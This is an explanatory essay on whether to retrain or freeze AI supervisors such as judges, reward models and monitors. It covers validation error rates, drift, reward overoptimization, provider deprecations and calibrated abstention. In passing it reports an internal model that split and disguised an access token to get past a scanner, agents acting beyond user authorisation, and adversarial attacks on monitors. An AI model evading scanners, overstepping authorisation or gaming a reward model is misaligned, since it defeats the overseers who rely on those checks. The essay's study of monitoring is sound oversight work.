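# Updating or Freezing a Trusted AI Supervisor

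## What a trusted supervisor is and what its validation shows

An AI supervisor is a model that judges the work of other AI systems. Developers use its verdicts to train those systems, to block what they are about to do, or to report what they have already done. People can do this work too, but they do it poorly at volume. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session and met, somewhere among the routine permission requests, one plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them refused it. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands. (Anthropic sells the product that contains the reviewer, and the testers were not working on code of their own, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.)

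Trust in an AI supervisor is based on test results, which show only how one version performed at one time. The agents it reviews change every few months, along with their tools and the rules they should follow. A supervisor that is never updated therefore becomes outdated, but retraining it produces a version that nobody has tested yet.

### What supervisors do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way of teaching a language model to give answers that people prefer. A supervisor called a reward model gives each answer a numerical score, which serves as the training signal, and the language model learns to raise that score. The language model can therefore learn the reward model's mistakes. Supervisors can also monitor a model during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several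 weeks and added a classifier to them before resuming. Some environments stayed paused because they needed an updated version of the classifier.

Other supervisors review what agents do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model replaces the human who would otherwise approve each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project go through without review, while shell commands, web requests and similar actions go to a classifier running on the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approval. Review can also happen afterwards, as when AI companies have models read their internal agents' transcripts and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers.

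Some supervisors filter content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an internal setting disabled both the blocking of dangerous biological material and the logging of what the filters had flagged. Anthropic then ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the period to find out what had got through, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The filters and the model that read the chats afterwards were both supervisors doing much the same job.

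A judge is a supervisor that is a language model and gives its verdict or preference in text. A classifier is any model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as "allow" and "block". Some models are both. The auto-mode classifier, for example, is a language model with written instructions, so it is also a judge. The type of supervisor matters for updating because an owner can rewrite a judge's instructions in an afternoon but can update a typical reward model only by changing its weights.

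### What validation consists of

Validation means the tests and audits that are the basis for trusting one version of a supervisor. They mostly measure two error rates. The miss rate is the share of violations that the supervisor passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags.

The most common test compares the supervisor's verdicts with human labels. For reward models, the test uses pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and counts how often the better one gets the higher score (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). One such set has 16,000 human-labelled pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of this type, concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, because the result also depends on the training setup.

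The first problem in validating a judge is that the human labels may be unreliable. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) checked three judges against two annotators. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with the other on 80.4% to 90.2%. The annotators labelled different claims, so differences in the material may explain some of the gap. But one judge flagged 12 claims that the more lenient annotator had accepted, and these are false alarms only if that annotator's standard is the right one. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with breaches of research integrity, had three people label about 1,000 responses. Agreement was lowest on what it calls covert prompts, both among the people and between the people and the judges. Its two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses, a higher rate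 than any two of the human annotators reached on their sample. This shows only that the judges are consistent, since two judges can share a mistake.

When violations are rare, a supervisor can also agree with humans on most cases and still miss most of the violations. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to look for errors in BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence should be grammatical. A panel of models agreed with the majority of human judges on 94.9% of pairs, more often than a five-person panel did. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a checker that approved everything would have been right about 94.5% of the time. The panel of models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, which means it found fewer than a third of the faulty ones even if every flag was correct.

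For this reason testers also run supervisors on known violations. Anthropic tested the auto-mode classifier on three sets and got three quite different results:

| Test set | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% misses |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% misses |

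The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for the everyday risk, but also the least certain. The supervisor missed about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

Adversarial testing goes further by having someone search for cases the supervisor gets wrong. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts, gave the successful ones to Anthropic, and retested the improved classifier on attacks Anthropic never had access to. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading that 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak spots.

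An audit also covers which cases reach the model and what happens to its flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, finds the published evidence on these points inadequate. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those flags survive later filtering and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

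### An invented example, and what zero misses proves

In a hypothetical example, a company runs coding agents, and a judge reads 100,000 of their transcripts a month to flag serious violations, such as an agent switching off a security check. In validation, the judge wrongly flagged 60 of 3,000 clean transcripts, a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flagged all 600 transcripts that contained a serious violation.

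The 2% is easy to use. If nearly all the monthly traffic is clean, people will have about 2,000 false alarms a month to deal with. The zero needs more care, because a judge with a small but real miss rate could also get through 600 cases without a miss. Let *p* be the true miss rate, and suppose that each of *n* violations has the same chance *p* of slipping through, independently of the others. The chance of no misses at all is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a perfect result would turn up only one time in twenty:

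(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With *n* = 600 the limit is 0.5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the judge misses fewer than about five in every thousand serious violations of the kind tested. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and were tempted to report the risk as zero.

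The derivation assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue of AI tests. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on any model succeeded. If those 720 attempts are independent, the limit on the success rate is 0.4%. If a scenario that fails once nearly always fails again, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the limit is 4.2%. The result is also weak evidence about the supervisor, because Anthropic reports that the same attacks had an average success rate of only 0.09% on its latest models with no permission checks, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch.

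The bound also assumes that the labels are right, that the 600 cases are a fair sample of the violations the judge will encounter, and that the company did not tune the judge on them. If the company had kept rewriting the judge's instructions until it judged all 600 correctly, its zero errors would be a result of the rewriting. Apollo's second set of attacks avoids this problem.

### One version, one distribution

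Every figure so far was measured on a particular version of a supervisor and a particular distribution of cases, meaning which kinds occur and how often. Results for the auto-mode classifier show how much the distribution matters. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions that followed, partly because more than a third of the actions that changed anything were edits inside the project, which never go to the classifier. On the actions it did evaluate, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and flagged 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and see no contradiction. That seems right, but a customer still doesn't know what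 rate to expect, because it depends on how vaguely the customer's own staff write their requests.

Thresholds also transfer poorly to new conditions. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested monitors meant to warn just before an agent in a group commits a violation. It set each monitor's threshold on neutral episodes, then applied it to episodes in which the agents faced incentives or pressure. The paper's own alarm warned of 81% of violations, a monitor using Google's Gemini 4 Argon warned of 66%, and one using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra warned of 1%. The GPT-6 Astra monitor's few warnings were all correct, and it did respectably at a threshold that suited the pooled cases, which suggests that the model could still tell the cases apart but the threshold was badly set.

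The distribution changes over time even when nobody decides to change it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and failed in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them at run time. Many such steps look harmless individually. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole course of the work, then tested it by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor did much better than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI judged its misses minor, but the replays covered only misbehaviour that somebody had already found.

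The version can change just as quietly. A footnote to Anthropic's comparison with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lists the exact releases tested and notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before, which could change the results.

### Kinds of change

An update is any change to a supervisor, and some updates leave more of the tested system in place than others. Adding reference material, such as a list of the company's own servers, leaves the weights and instructions unchanged but still changes verdicts. Anthropic responded to Apollo's attacks mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The updated classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

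New instructions or a new threshold can change the error rates a lot without any training. The auto-mode classifier makes two passes over the same input, and only the final instruction differs. The first pass, which is instructed to lean towards blocking, has 8.5% false alarms and misses 6.6% of the 52 real cases. The second pass reasons carefully about whatever the first one flagged, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

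Further training changes the supervisor's weights and may change any of its verdicts, including those on matters the new data didn't cover. Switching to a new base model replaces the weights entirely and keeps at most the instructions and the training recipe. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own training setup instead of using the tested model as it is. This is sensible advice, but the resulting reward model has not yet been scored itself.

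### The dilemma

Write *m*(old, then) for the miss rate that validation estimated: the old version on the cases of its time. An owner who updates needs to know *m*(new, now), and the difference between the two splits into two parts:

*m*(new, now) − *m*(old, then) = [*m*(old, now) − *m*(old, then)] + [*m*(new, now) − *m*(old, now)]

The first bracket is the effect of time on the old version, and the second is the effect of the update. A frozen supervisor keeps the weights, instructions and thresholds it had when validated, so the second bracket is zero, and its owner accepts the first without knowing its size. An owner who updates is betting that the second bracket is negative and large enough to cancel the first. The original validation measured neither effect, so in the invented company the 0.5% limit becomes weaker evidence whether the owner freezes the supervisor or updates it.

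A fresh test would settle the matter, but violations to test on are scarce. Anthropic had only 52 real cases because each required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to catch and label it. Even with no misses, 52 cases only limit the miss rate to 5.8%. To get back to a limit of 0.5% for a new version, the invented company needs 600 violations of the sort that agents commit now, and a single miss among them would raise the limit to about 0.8%. Synthetic violations can fill the gap, though GovAI points out that they are informative only if they resemble real attacks. The company can rerun its original 600, but that measures *m*(new, then), the new version's miss rate on the old cases.

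## What a frozen supervisor gets wrong as time passes

A frozen supervisor should always give the same verdict on the same input, but its error rates still change because the inputs change. This is the effect of time on the old version, the first bracket in the equation above, and it has four causes. The systems under review start to write differently and better. People give them new kinds of work. Facts change after the supervisor's training data ends. And when developers train a system on the supervisor's scores, the system learns where those scores are wrong.

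Different causes of error need different fixes. A list of recent events helps a judge trained before a new law passed, but it does not help a judge follow a stronger model's proof.

### Better answers and new questions

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how newer models' answers and new questions affect a judge's performance. To simulate the passage of time, they sorted nine open models into a weak group and a strong group by how often a single attempt solved a problem from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems. The weak group had four older or smaller models, such as Gemma-2-9B, which solved 17% to 26%. The strong group had five newer or larger models, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which solved 42% to 50%. The weak group represents the models available when an owner trains a judge, and the strong group represents those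 released later. The same split appeared on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields from law to psychology.

Each test item is a question with two answers by the same model, one right and one wrong, and the judge has to pick the right one. It gets credit only if it picks correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. Singh and colleagues trained three judge models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) with three recipes. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learns to imitate correct, explained verdicts written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer a correct explained verdict to an incorrect one. The third recipe combines the two. The researchers trained every judge once on weak answers and once on strong answers to the same questions.

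*A*(weak, strong) is the accuracy of a judge trained on weak answers and tested on strong ones. The table gives the range across judges and recipes, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's raw accuracies. Llama-3.1-8B has no MMLU-Pro results.

| Measure | Definition | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | *A*(weak, strong) − *A*(weak, weak) | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
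| RefreshAdvantage | *A*(strong, strong) − *A*(weak, strong) | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | *A*(strong, weak) − *A*(weak, weak) | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| QuestionGen | accuracy on questions absent from training − accuracy on training questions with new answers | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

Every FutureProof value is negative, so every judge did worse on the newer models' answers than on answers like those it was trained on. Stale training doesn't explain all of that loss. Before any training as judges, the same three models also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the stronger models' answers to DeepScaleR problems, apparently because mistakes in those answers are harder to spot. On MMLU-Pro, the untrained models lost about as much as the trained ones.

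RefreshAdvantage avoids this confusion because both judges grade the same strong answers. Owners also need this number because it compares keeping the old judge with training a new one. It was positive every time. (The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but its raw accuracies show that gain for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe and a 4.4-point gain for Mistral-24B with DPO.) Judges trained on strong answers also performed fairly well on weak ones, losing at most 3.3 points and sometimes gaining.

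Accuracy drops more when the questions are new than when only the answers are. The best judge, Mistral-24B with the combined recipe and strong training answers, scored 81.3% on fresh answers to questions from its training set and 71.1% on questions it had not seen. It may have remembered some solutions to the training questions. The unseen questions were also olympiad problems, so the drop could be larger for a new kind of task, which nobody tested here.

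Singh and colleagues also tried continued training, in which a judge trained on old, weak answers gets one more pass of DPO on new, strong ones. They conclude that this balances accuracy on the two better, and the gap did shrink for all three judges, but for two of them mainly because accuracy on the old answers fell, by 1.1 and 1.7 points. Accuracy on the new answers hardly changed for those two, going from 54.9% to 54.8% for Ministral-8B and from 65.4% to 66.1% for Mistral-24B. Only Llama-3.1-8B gained much, rising from 33.9% to 37.2%. Judges trained from scratch on the new answers were still about four points more accurate on them, although they had three passes over that data instead of one.

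It is hard to say how much of this applies to a supervisor in use today. The judges are small, every answer can be checked against a key, and the timeline is a simulation in which some of the "later" models are simply bigger. A judge that runs on a general-purpose model with written instructions was never trained on a set of weak answers that could become outdated, although the untrained models' losses suggest that it would get worse too. The direction of the effect is probably general, but its size differed a lot even between maths and multiple choice.

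### Facts that changed after the training data ended

A judge's knowledge of the world ends at its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. *CANDY* (2025), a test of how well language models check Chinese misinformation, gave each model 200 time-sensitive claims and found factual inconsistencies at a rate of 75%. On average, the models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time. *RealFactBench* (2025) also found that accuracy was significantly lower on claims from after 2025 than on claims from before 2024. Such comparisons may understate the problem because, as *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) points out, a claim made after the cutoff can concern an event from before it.

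The obvious fix is to give the judge the right answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges accept a reference answer that contradicts what they learned in training. They replaced the reference answers to questions with different names or terms and asked thirteen judges to mark answers strictly against the new references. On FreshQA, a set of questions chosen because facts change, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the new reference was random. The worst errors came when judges rejected answers that matched the new reference. A frozen judge would raise false alarms about true recent facts in the same way.

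However, the swapped references were false, which partly excuses the judges' errors. A real change of fact is more like the swaps in which Lee and colleagues used a plausible wrong answer, and on those GPT-4o's score fell only from 98.0% to 89.6%. When they swapped in the judge's own answer, the loss nearly disappeared, which suggests that the judges could do the task but failed when the reference contradicted their own answer. Instructions and worked examples did not fix the problem.

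Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't remove the weakness. That holds for size within a model family, but some newer judges in their results have largely lost it. GPT-5 went from 97.6% to 95.1% on the random swaps. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 3.8 points, against 28.4 for the version that doesn't. An owner who froze a GPT-4o judge has therefore kept a fault that switching to one of these newer judges would mostly fix.

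A judge that does follow its reference material can be misled when that material is out of date. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. The judges saw the old document and its successor, and in some runs also a record of which standards had replaced which. The researchers deleted half the replacements from that record. On the 24 outdated citations affected, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the documents alone and 1 when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the open model Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. These deletions were random, whereas a frozen record lacks the newest replacements. Still, if an owner freezes a reference list along with the judge, the list gains a gap each time a document is replaced, and the judge may then miss errors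 it would have caught without the list.

Owners can at least find out when a judge's knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on dated events that nobody could have predicted and finds the point where their scores drop sharply. One model got full marks on only 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. Cases that depend on events after a judge's cutoff deserve a second look from a person.

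### Systems that learn the supervisor's errors

Better models, new tasks and new facts would affect a frozen supervisor even if nobody acted on its scores. The remaining cause, overoptimization, arises only when somebody uses the scores to improve a system, and its effect grows at the pace of the training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard account of it.

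Measuring the effect with human raters would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then froze each small model and optimised a language model against it, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one the small model scores highest. With more optimisation, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

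They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the language model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gold score *R* followed two simple curves:

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how much the reward model gets right, and β how quickly its errors reduce the gain. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n*, and at log *d* = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, more training makes the answers worse while the score the developer sees keeps rising.

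This happens partly because choosing high-scoring answers also favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. But the simple kind of noise that Gao and colleagues analysed would only slow the gain, not reverse it. They attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the language model ends up writing very long ones. Larger reward models and more training data both helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing.

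The experiment uses a gold model in place of human labelers, so it doesn't capture any of the ways human labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, so dropping the reward model doesn't remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the data behind the reward model. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*, in their theoretical model

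gain ≤ σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers and *p* is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

For a frozen reward model, *M* is fixed at the freeze. Once *K* passes log(1 + 2*pM*), further optimisation can only do harm. Collecting more of the same data raises the ceiling slowly. With *p* = 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million adds about 9%. But Aouad and colleagues assume that the pairs were chosen without any knowledge of which answers are good, so the bound doesn't limit repeated retraining on the language model's newest answers, which "Using the old and new supervisors together" covers.

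The judge in the invented company only flags transcripts for people to read, so no agent is trained against it. But if the developers compare ten candidate agents and release the one with the fewest flags, they still apply a little optimization pressure, because this is best-of-*n* selection with the judge as the scorer.

### What freezing requires

A frozen supervisor needs the same serving software it was validated with, as well as the same weights, instructions and threshold. Serving software means the program that runs the model, along with its numerical precision, its sampling settings and the template it wraps around each input.

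The template is easy to overlook, but many templates insert today's date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested the effect of changing only that date. Some dates made a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. With plausible dates, the overall loss of accuracy nearly disappeared, but individual answers still changed. An owner who wants identical verdicts therefore has to fix the date too, and the judge will then keep operating as if it were still the month it was validated.

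The owner can check for all of this by storing a few hundred old inputs with their original scores and verdicts and rerunning them every week. If the supervisor's sampling is deterministic, any difference in the results means that some part of the system has changed. The check takes little work and needs no human labels.

### When the provider retires the judge

Owners who reach a judge through a company's servers control little beyond its instructions and threshold. Shah and colleagues ran three of their judges through a service that set the sampling temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) and the random seed itself, and reported neither. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings removed from the API version of 21 October 2026, and any request to that version that includes it fails. Singh and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, where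 the model always picks the most likely next word, but an owner using that version can no longer do so.

Eventually the provider retires the model itself. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and shut it down on 30 November, about fourteen months after the date in the model's name. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the judges in Shah and colleagues' November 2026 paper, is due for retirement on 22 January 2027. Sonnet 4.6, the model behind the auto-mode classifier as first described, is safe from retirement only until 17 February 2027. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of old models and hopes to make them available again at some point, but for now an owner's requests to a retired model return an error.

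OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026, but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Its schedule includes no explanation for the difference. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

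A model's retirement doesn't necessarily mean that anything was wrong with it. In an email about an earlier round of shutdowns, which a user copied to the company's forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gave reliability and a simpler choice of models as its reasons.

A custom judge trained on a provider's platform can still be frozen and retired against its owner's wishes. From 6 January 2027, even existing OpenAI customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs, so a judge fine-tuned there will be frozen. It will then shut down when its base model does.

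A hosted judge can also change without its owner noticing. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, lets customers choose whether a deployment stays on one model version or moves to a newer one. A support answer on the Microsoft documentation site recommends that customers' software refer to the deployment's name rather than a fixed version. That is sensible for a chatbot, which should keep working after an upgrade, but it could let a different model replace a validated judge under the same name.

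When a provider withdraws the model, the owner has to update even if updating is a bad idea. If the invented company rented its judge from Anthropic, it would have about two months to choose a replacement and collect 600 current violations to test it on. The only sure protection is an open model, whose weights the company can store and run itself. An open model may be less accurate, though. Given only the documents, Gemma 4 26B caught 13 of Shah and colleagues' 24 outdated citations, while two of the three hosted judges each caught 23.

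### Measuring the decay

The company can follow its judge's false-alarm rate by having people label a random sample of transcripts every month:

1. Draw the sample from all of the month's traffic, flagged and passed alike, and hide the judge's verdicts from the labellers.
2. Mix in some transcripts that people already labelled during validation. If the labels on these change, the human standard has moved, and the judge may be fine.
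3. Count the false alarms and compare them with a limit set in advance.
4. For every error, note which version of the agent produced the transcript, what kind of task it was, and whether the verdict depended on a recent fact. Over several months this shows which cause of decay is at work.

Suppose that the company wants to notice a rise in the false-alarm rate from 2% to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a needless alert in any month, and wants an 80% chance of an alert when the rise is real. The usual approximation for the number of clean transcripts is

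*n* = [(1.645 √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 √(0.05 × 0.95)) / (0.05 − 0.02)]² ≈ 190

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. False alarms come in whole numbers, so the exact binomial probabilities are a better guide. With 200 clean transcripts, the company should expect 4 false alarms at the old rate and 10 at the new one. If it raises an alert at 8 or more, a needless alert has a probability of 4.9% and a real rise triggers one 79% of the time. With 300 transcripts and a limit of 11, the figures are 4.1% and 89%.

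So about 200 labels a month are enough, but a 4.9% chance of a needless alert each month becomes a 45% chance of at least one in a year. The company can reduce this risk by labelling a second sample of 200 whenever the first reaches the limit, and acting only if the second does too. That cuts the yearly chance of acting needlessly to about 3%. If there is a real rise, both samples will reach the limit 62% of the time in any one month, and 86% of the time within two months.

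The 2% baseline is an estimate. Sixty false alarms in 3,000 transcripts are compatible with a true rate of 2.5%, and at that rate 8 or more false alarms would occur in about 13% of months even if the supervisor had not decayed.

The company can learn more from the same amount of labelling because it already knows how many transcripts the judge flagged. If flags rise from 2,000 a month to 5,000, either the judge or the agents have got worse, and labelling 100 of the flagged transcripts will usually show which. The batch should also include passed transcripts, so that the labellers can't tell the judge's verdict on each one. *BlindToChange* (2026), a test of whether AI agents notice that facts have changed, checked its judge this way. For each category and type of question, one author labelled 100 answers that the judge had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, without seeing the verdicts.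 Before equal samples like these are used to calculate an error rate, they need to be weighted by the real proportions of accepted and rejected answers.

The company's 200 labels a month would rarely include a miss. Even if one transcript in a thousand contained a serious violation, and the judge had decayed so far that it missed one in twenty violations, a miss would turn up only once in 20,000 transcripts, or about once every eight years. To find out whether the miss rate has changed, the company has to keep collecting violations that current agents commit and run the frozen judge on them.

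## Bringing a supervisor up to date without changing its weights

Suppose the invented company's agents start using a software library that came out after the judge's training data ended. The library's standard setup call switches off an older certificate check, which the library replaces with its own strict one. The call is safe, but the judge flags about half of the transcripts that contain it. If 4,000 of the 100,000 monthly transcripts use the library, the judge raises about 2,000 false alarms on those and about 1,900 on the rest, so the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3.9%. The company can't exempt the library, because one of the library's options switches off both checks, which is a serious violation.

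The judge computes a suspicion score from its weights *w*, its instructions *I*, any reference documents *D* and the transcript *x*, and flags the transcript if the score exceeds a threshold *t*:

flag *x* if *f*ᵥᵥ(*I*, *D*, *x*) > *t*

The company can change what gets flagged without changing the judge's weights, by withholding some transcripts from the judge, moving *t*, rewriting *I* or adding to *D*. The table lists these changes roughly in order of how much of the validation they affect.

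| Measure | What goes in | What still holds | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer cases to people | A rule for choosing the cases | The judge's verdicts on all other cases | The rule and the people |
| Reset the threshold | Recent labelled cases | The order in which the judge ranks cases | Both error rates at the new threshold |
| Revise the criteria | New instructions | The human labels on the old test cases | All the judge's verdicts |
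| Supply documents | Dated documents chosen for each case | Verdicts on cases that get no document | Verdicts on cases that do, and the choice of documents |

### Sending cases to people

The simplest rule is to have a person review every transcript that uses a library newer than the judge's knowledge cutoff. The judge's verdicts on the other 96,000 transcripts stay the same, so the old error rates still apply to them as well as before. Reviewers now read about 5,900 transcripts a month instead of 3,900. They were already reading the 2,000 false alarms, so the additional 2,000 are library transcripts the judge would have passed, which could contain the dangerous option.

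Such a rule works only for changes that somebody has noticed. Another approach is to let the judge abstain when its confidence is low. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose the confidence level so that the remaining verdicts come with a guarantee:

1. Collect a calibration set of cases with human labels (usually 500 in their experiments), and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
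2. Start with a very strict confidence level λ, such as 0.999. Count the *n* cases at or above it and the *k* cases among them where the judge disagrees with the human label.
3. Find the highest true disagreement rate *R* that is still compatible with so few disagreements, where δ is the accepted chance of error: *R*⁺(λ) = max{*R* : P(Bin(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ}.
4. Lower λ in small steps, and keep the last value before *R*⁺ exceeds the tolerated disagreement rate α.

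For example, let α and δ both be 10%. If 300 cases are above some level and the judge disagrees with people on 20, the upper limit is about 9%, so λ can go lower. If the next level has 350 cases and 30 disagreements, the limit is about 11%, and the procedure stops at the previous level. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set,

P(judge agrees with human | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

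GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between two chatbots' answers about 78% of the time. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement and had cheaper judges assess each case first, passing it to GPT-4 when the cheaper ones weren't confident enough. The system judged 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they instead accepted every verdict in which GPT-4's confidence was above 0.85, they met the target in 0.1% of splits. *SCOPE* (2026) adds a similar layer to existing judges without retraining them, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee to choices among more than two answers.

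The proof assumes that live cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tried a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The 85% target still held in 91% of splits, though the system judged only 55% of cases. This is encouraging for an owner whose agents get a new model, but the conversations came from the same platform, so the result is little evidence about new kinds of work. *CS-WCP* (2026) offers a guarantee that covers changes in the proportions of known groups of cases, but a new library is a new group, which the guarantee doesn't cover. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which guarantees of this type fail after a shift unless somebody verifies them again.

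Another weakness of the guarantee for the invented company is that it averages over all cases. When violations are rare, a judge can meet the target and still miss most of them, so the company should calibrate on violations alone. If the judge is confident about 450 of the 600 validated violations and catches all 450, the upper limit on its miss rate for such cases is 3/450, or 0.67%. People would review the other 150.

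Abstention also fails when the judge is confident and wrong. If the judge is sure about 1,500 of its 2,000 false alarms on the library, it abstains on only the other 500. Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge may not help much either, because small decision models and language-model judges tend to err on the same items, according to a finding cited in *SHIFT-JEV*.

### Resetting the threshold

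Changing the threshold changes the verdict only on cases that score between the old and new values. If the company stored the judge's scores during validation, it can recount the validation errors at the new threshold without running the judge again. It should choose the threshold using half of the violations and check it on the other half. That leaves 300 violations for the check, so the upper limit on the miss rate will be 1% at best.

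This works well for a judge that still ranks cases well but scores them all too high or too low, as seems to have happened with the GPT-6 Astra monitor that warned of only 1% of violations. It's a poor fix for the library. Suppose the judge flags scores above 0.5 and the safe setup call usually scores about 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.75 might clear 1,600 of the 2,000 false alarms, but if 30 of the 600 validated violations also score below 0.75, the measured miss rate rises from zero to 5%. Rescaling the scores can't help if it keeps them in the same order. Raising the threshold only for library transcripts would leave other verdicts unchanged, but the company has no violations involving the library to test it on.

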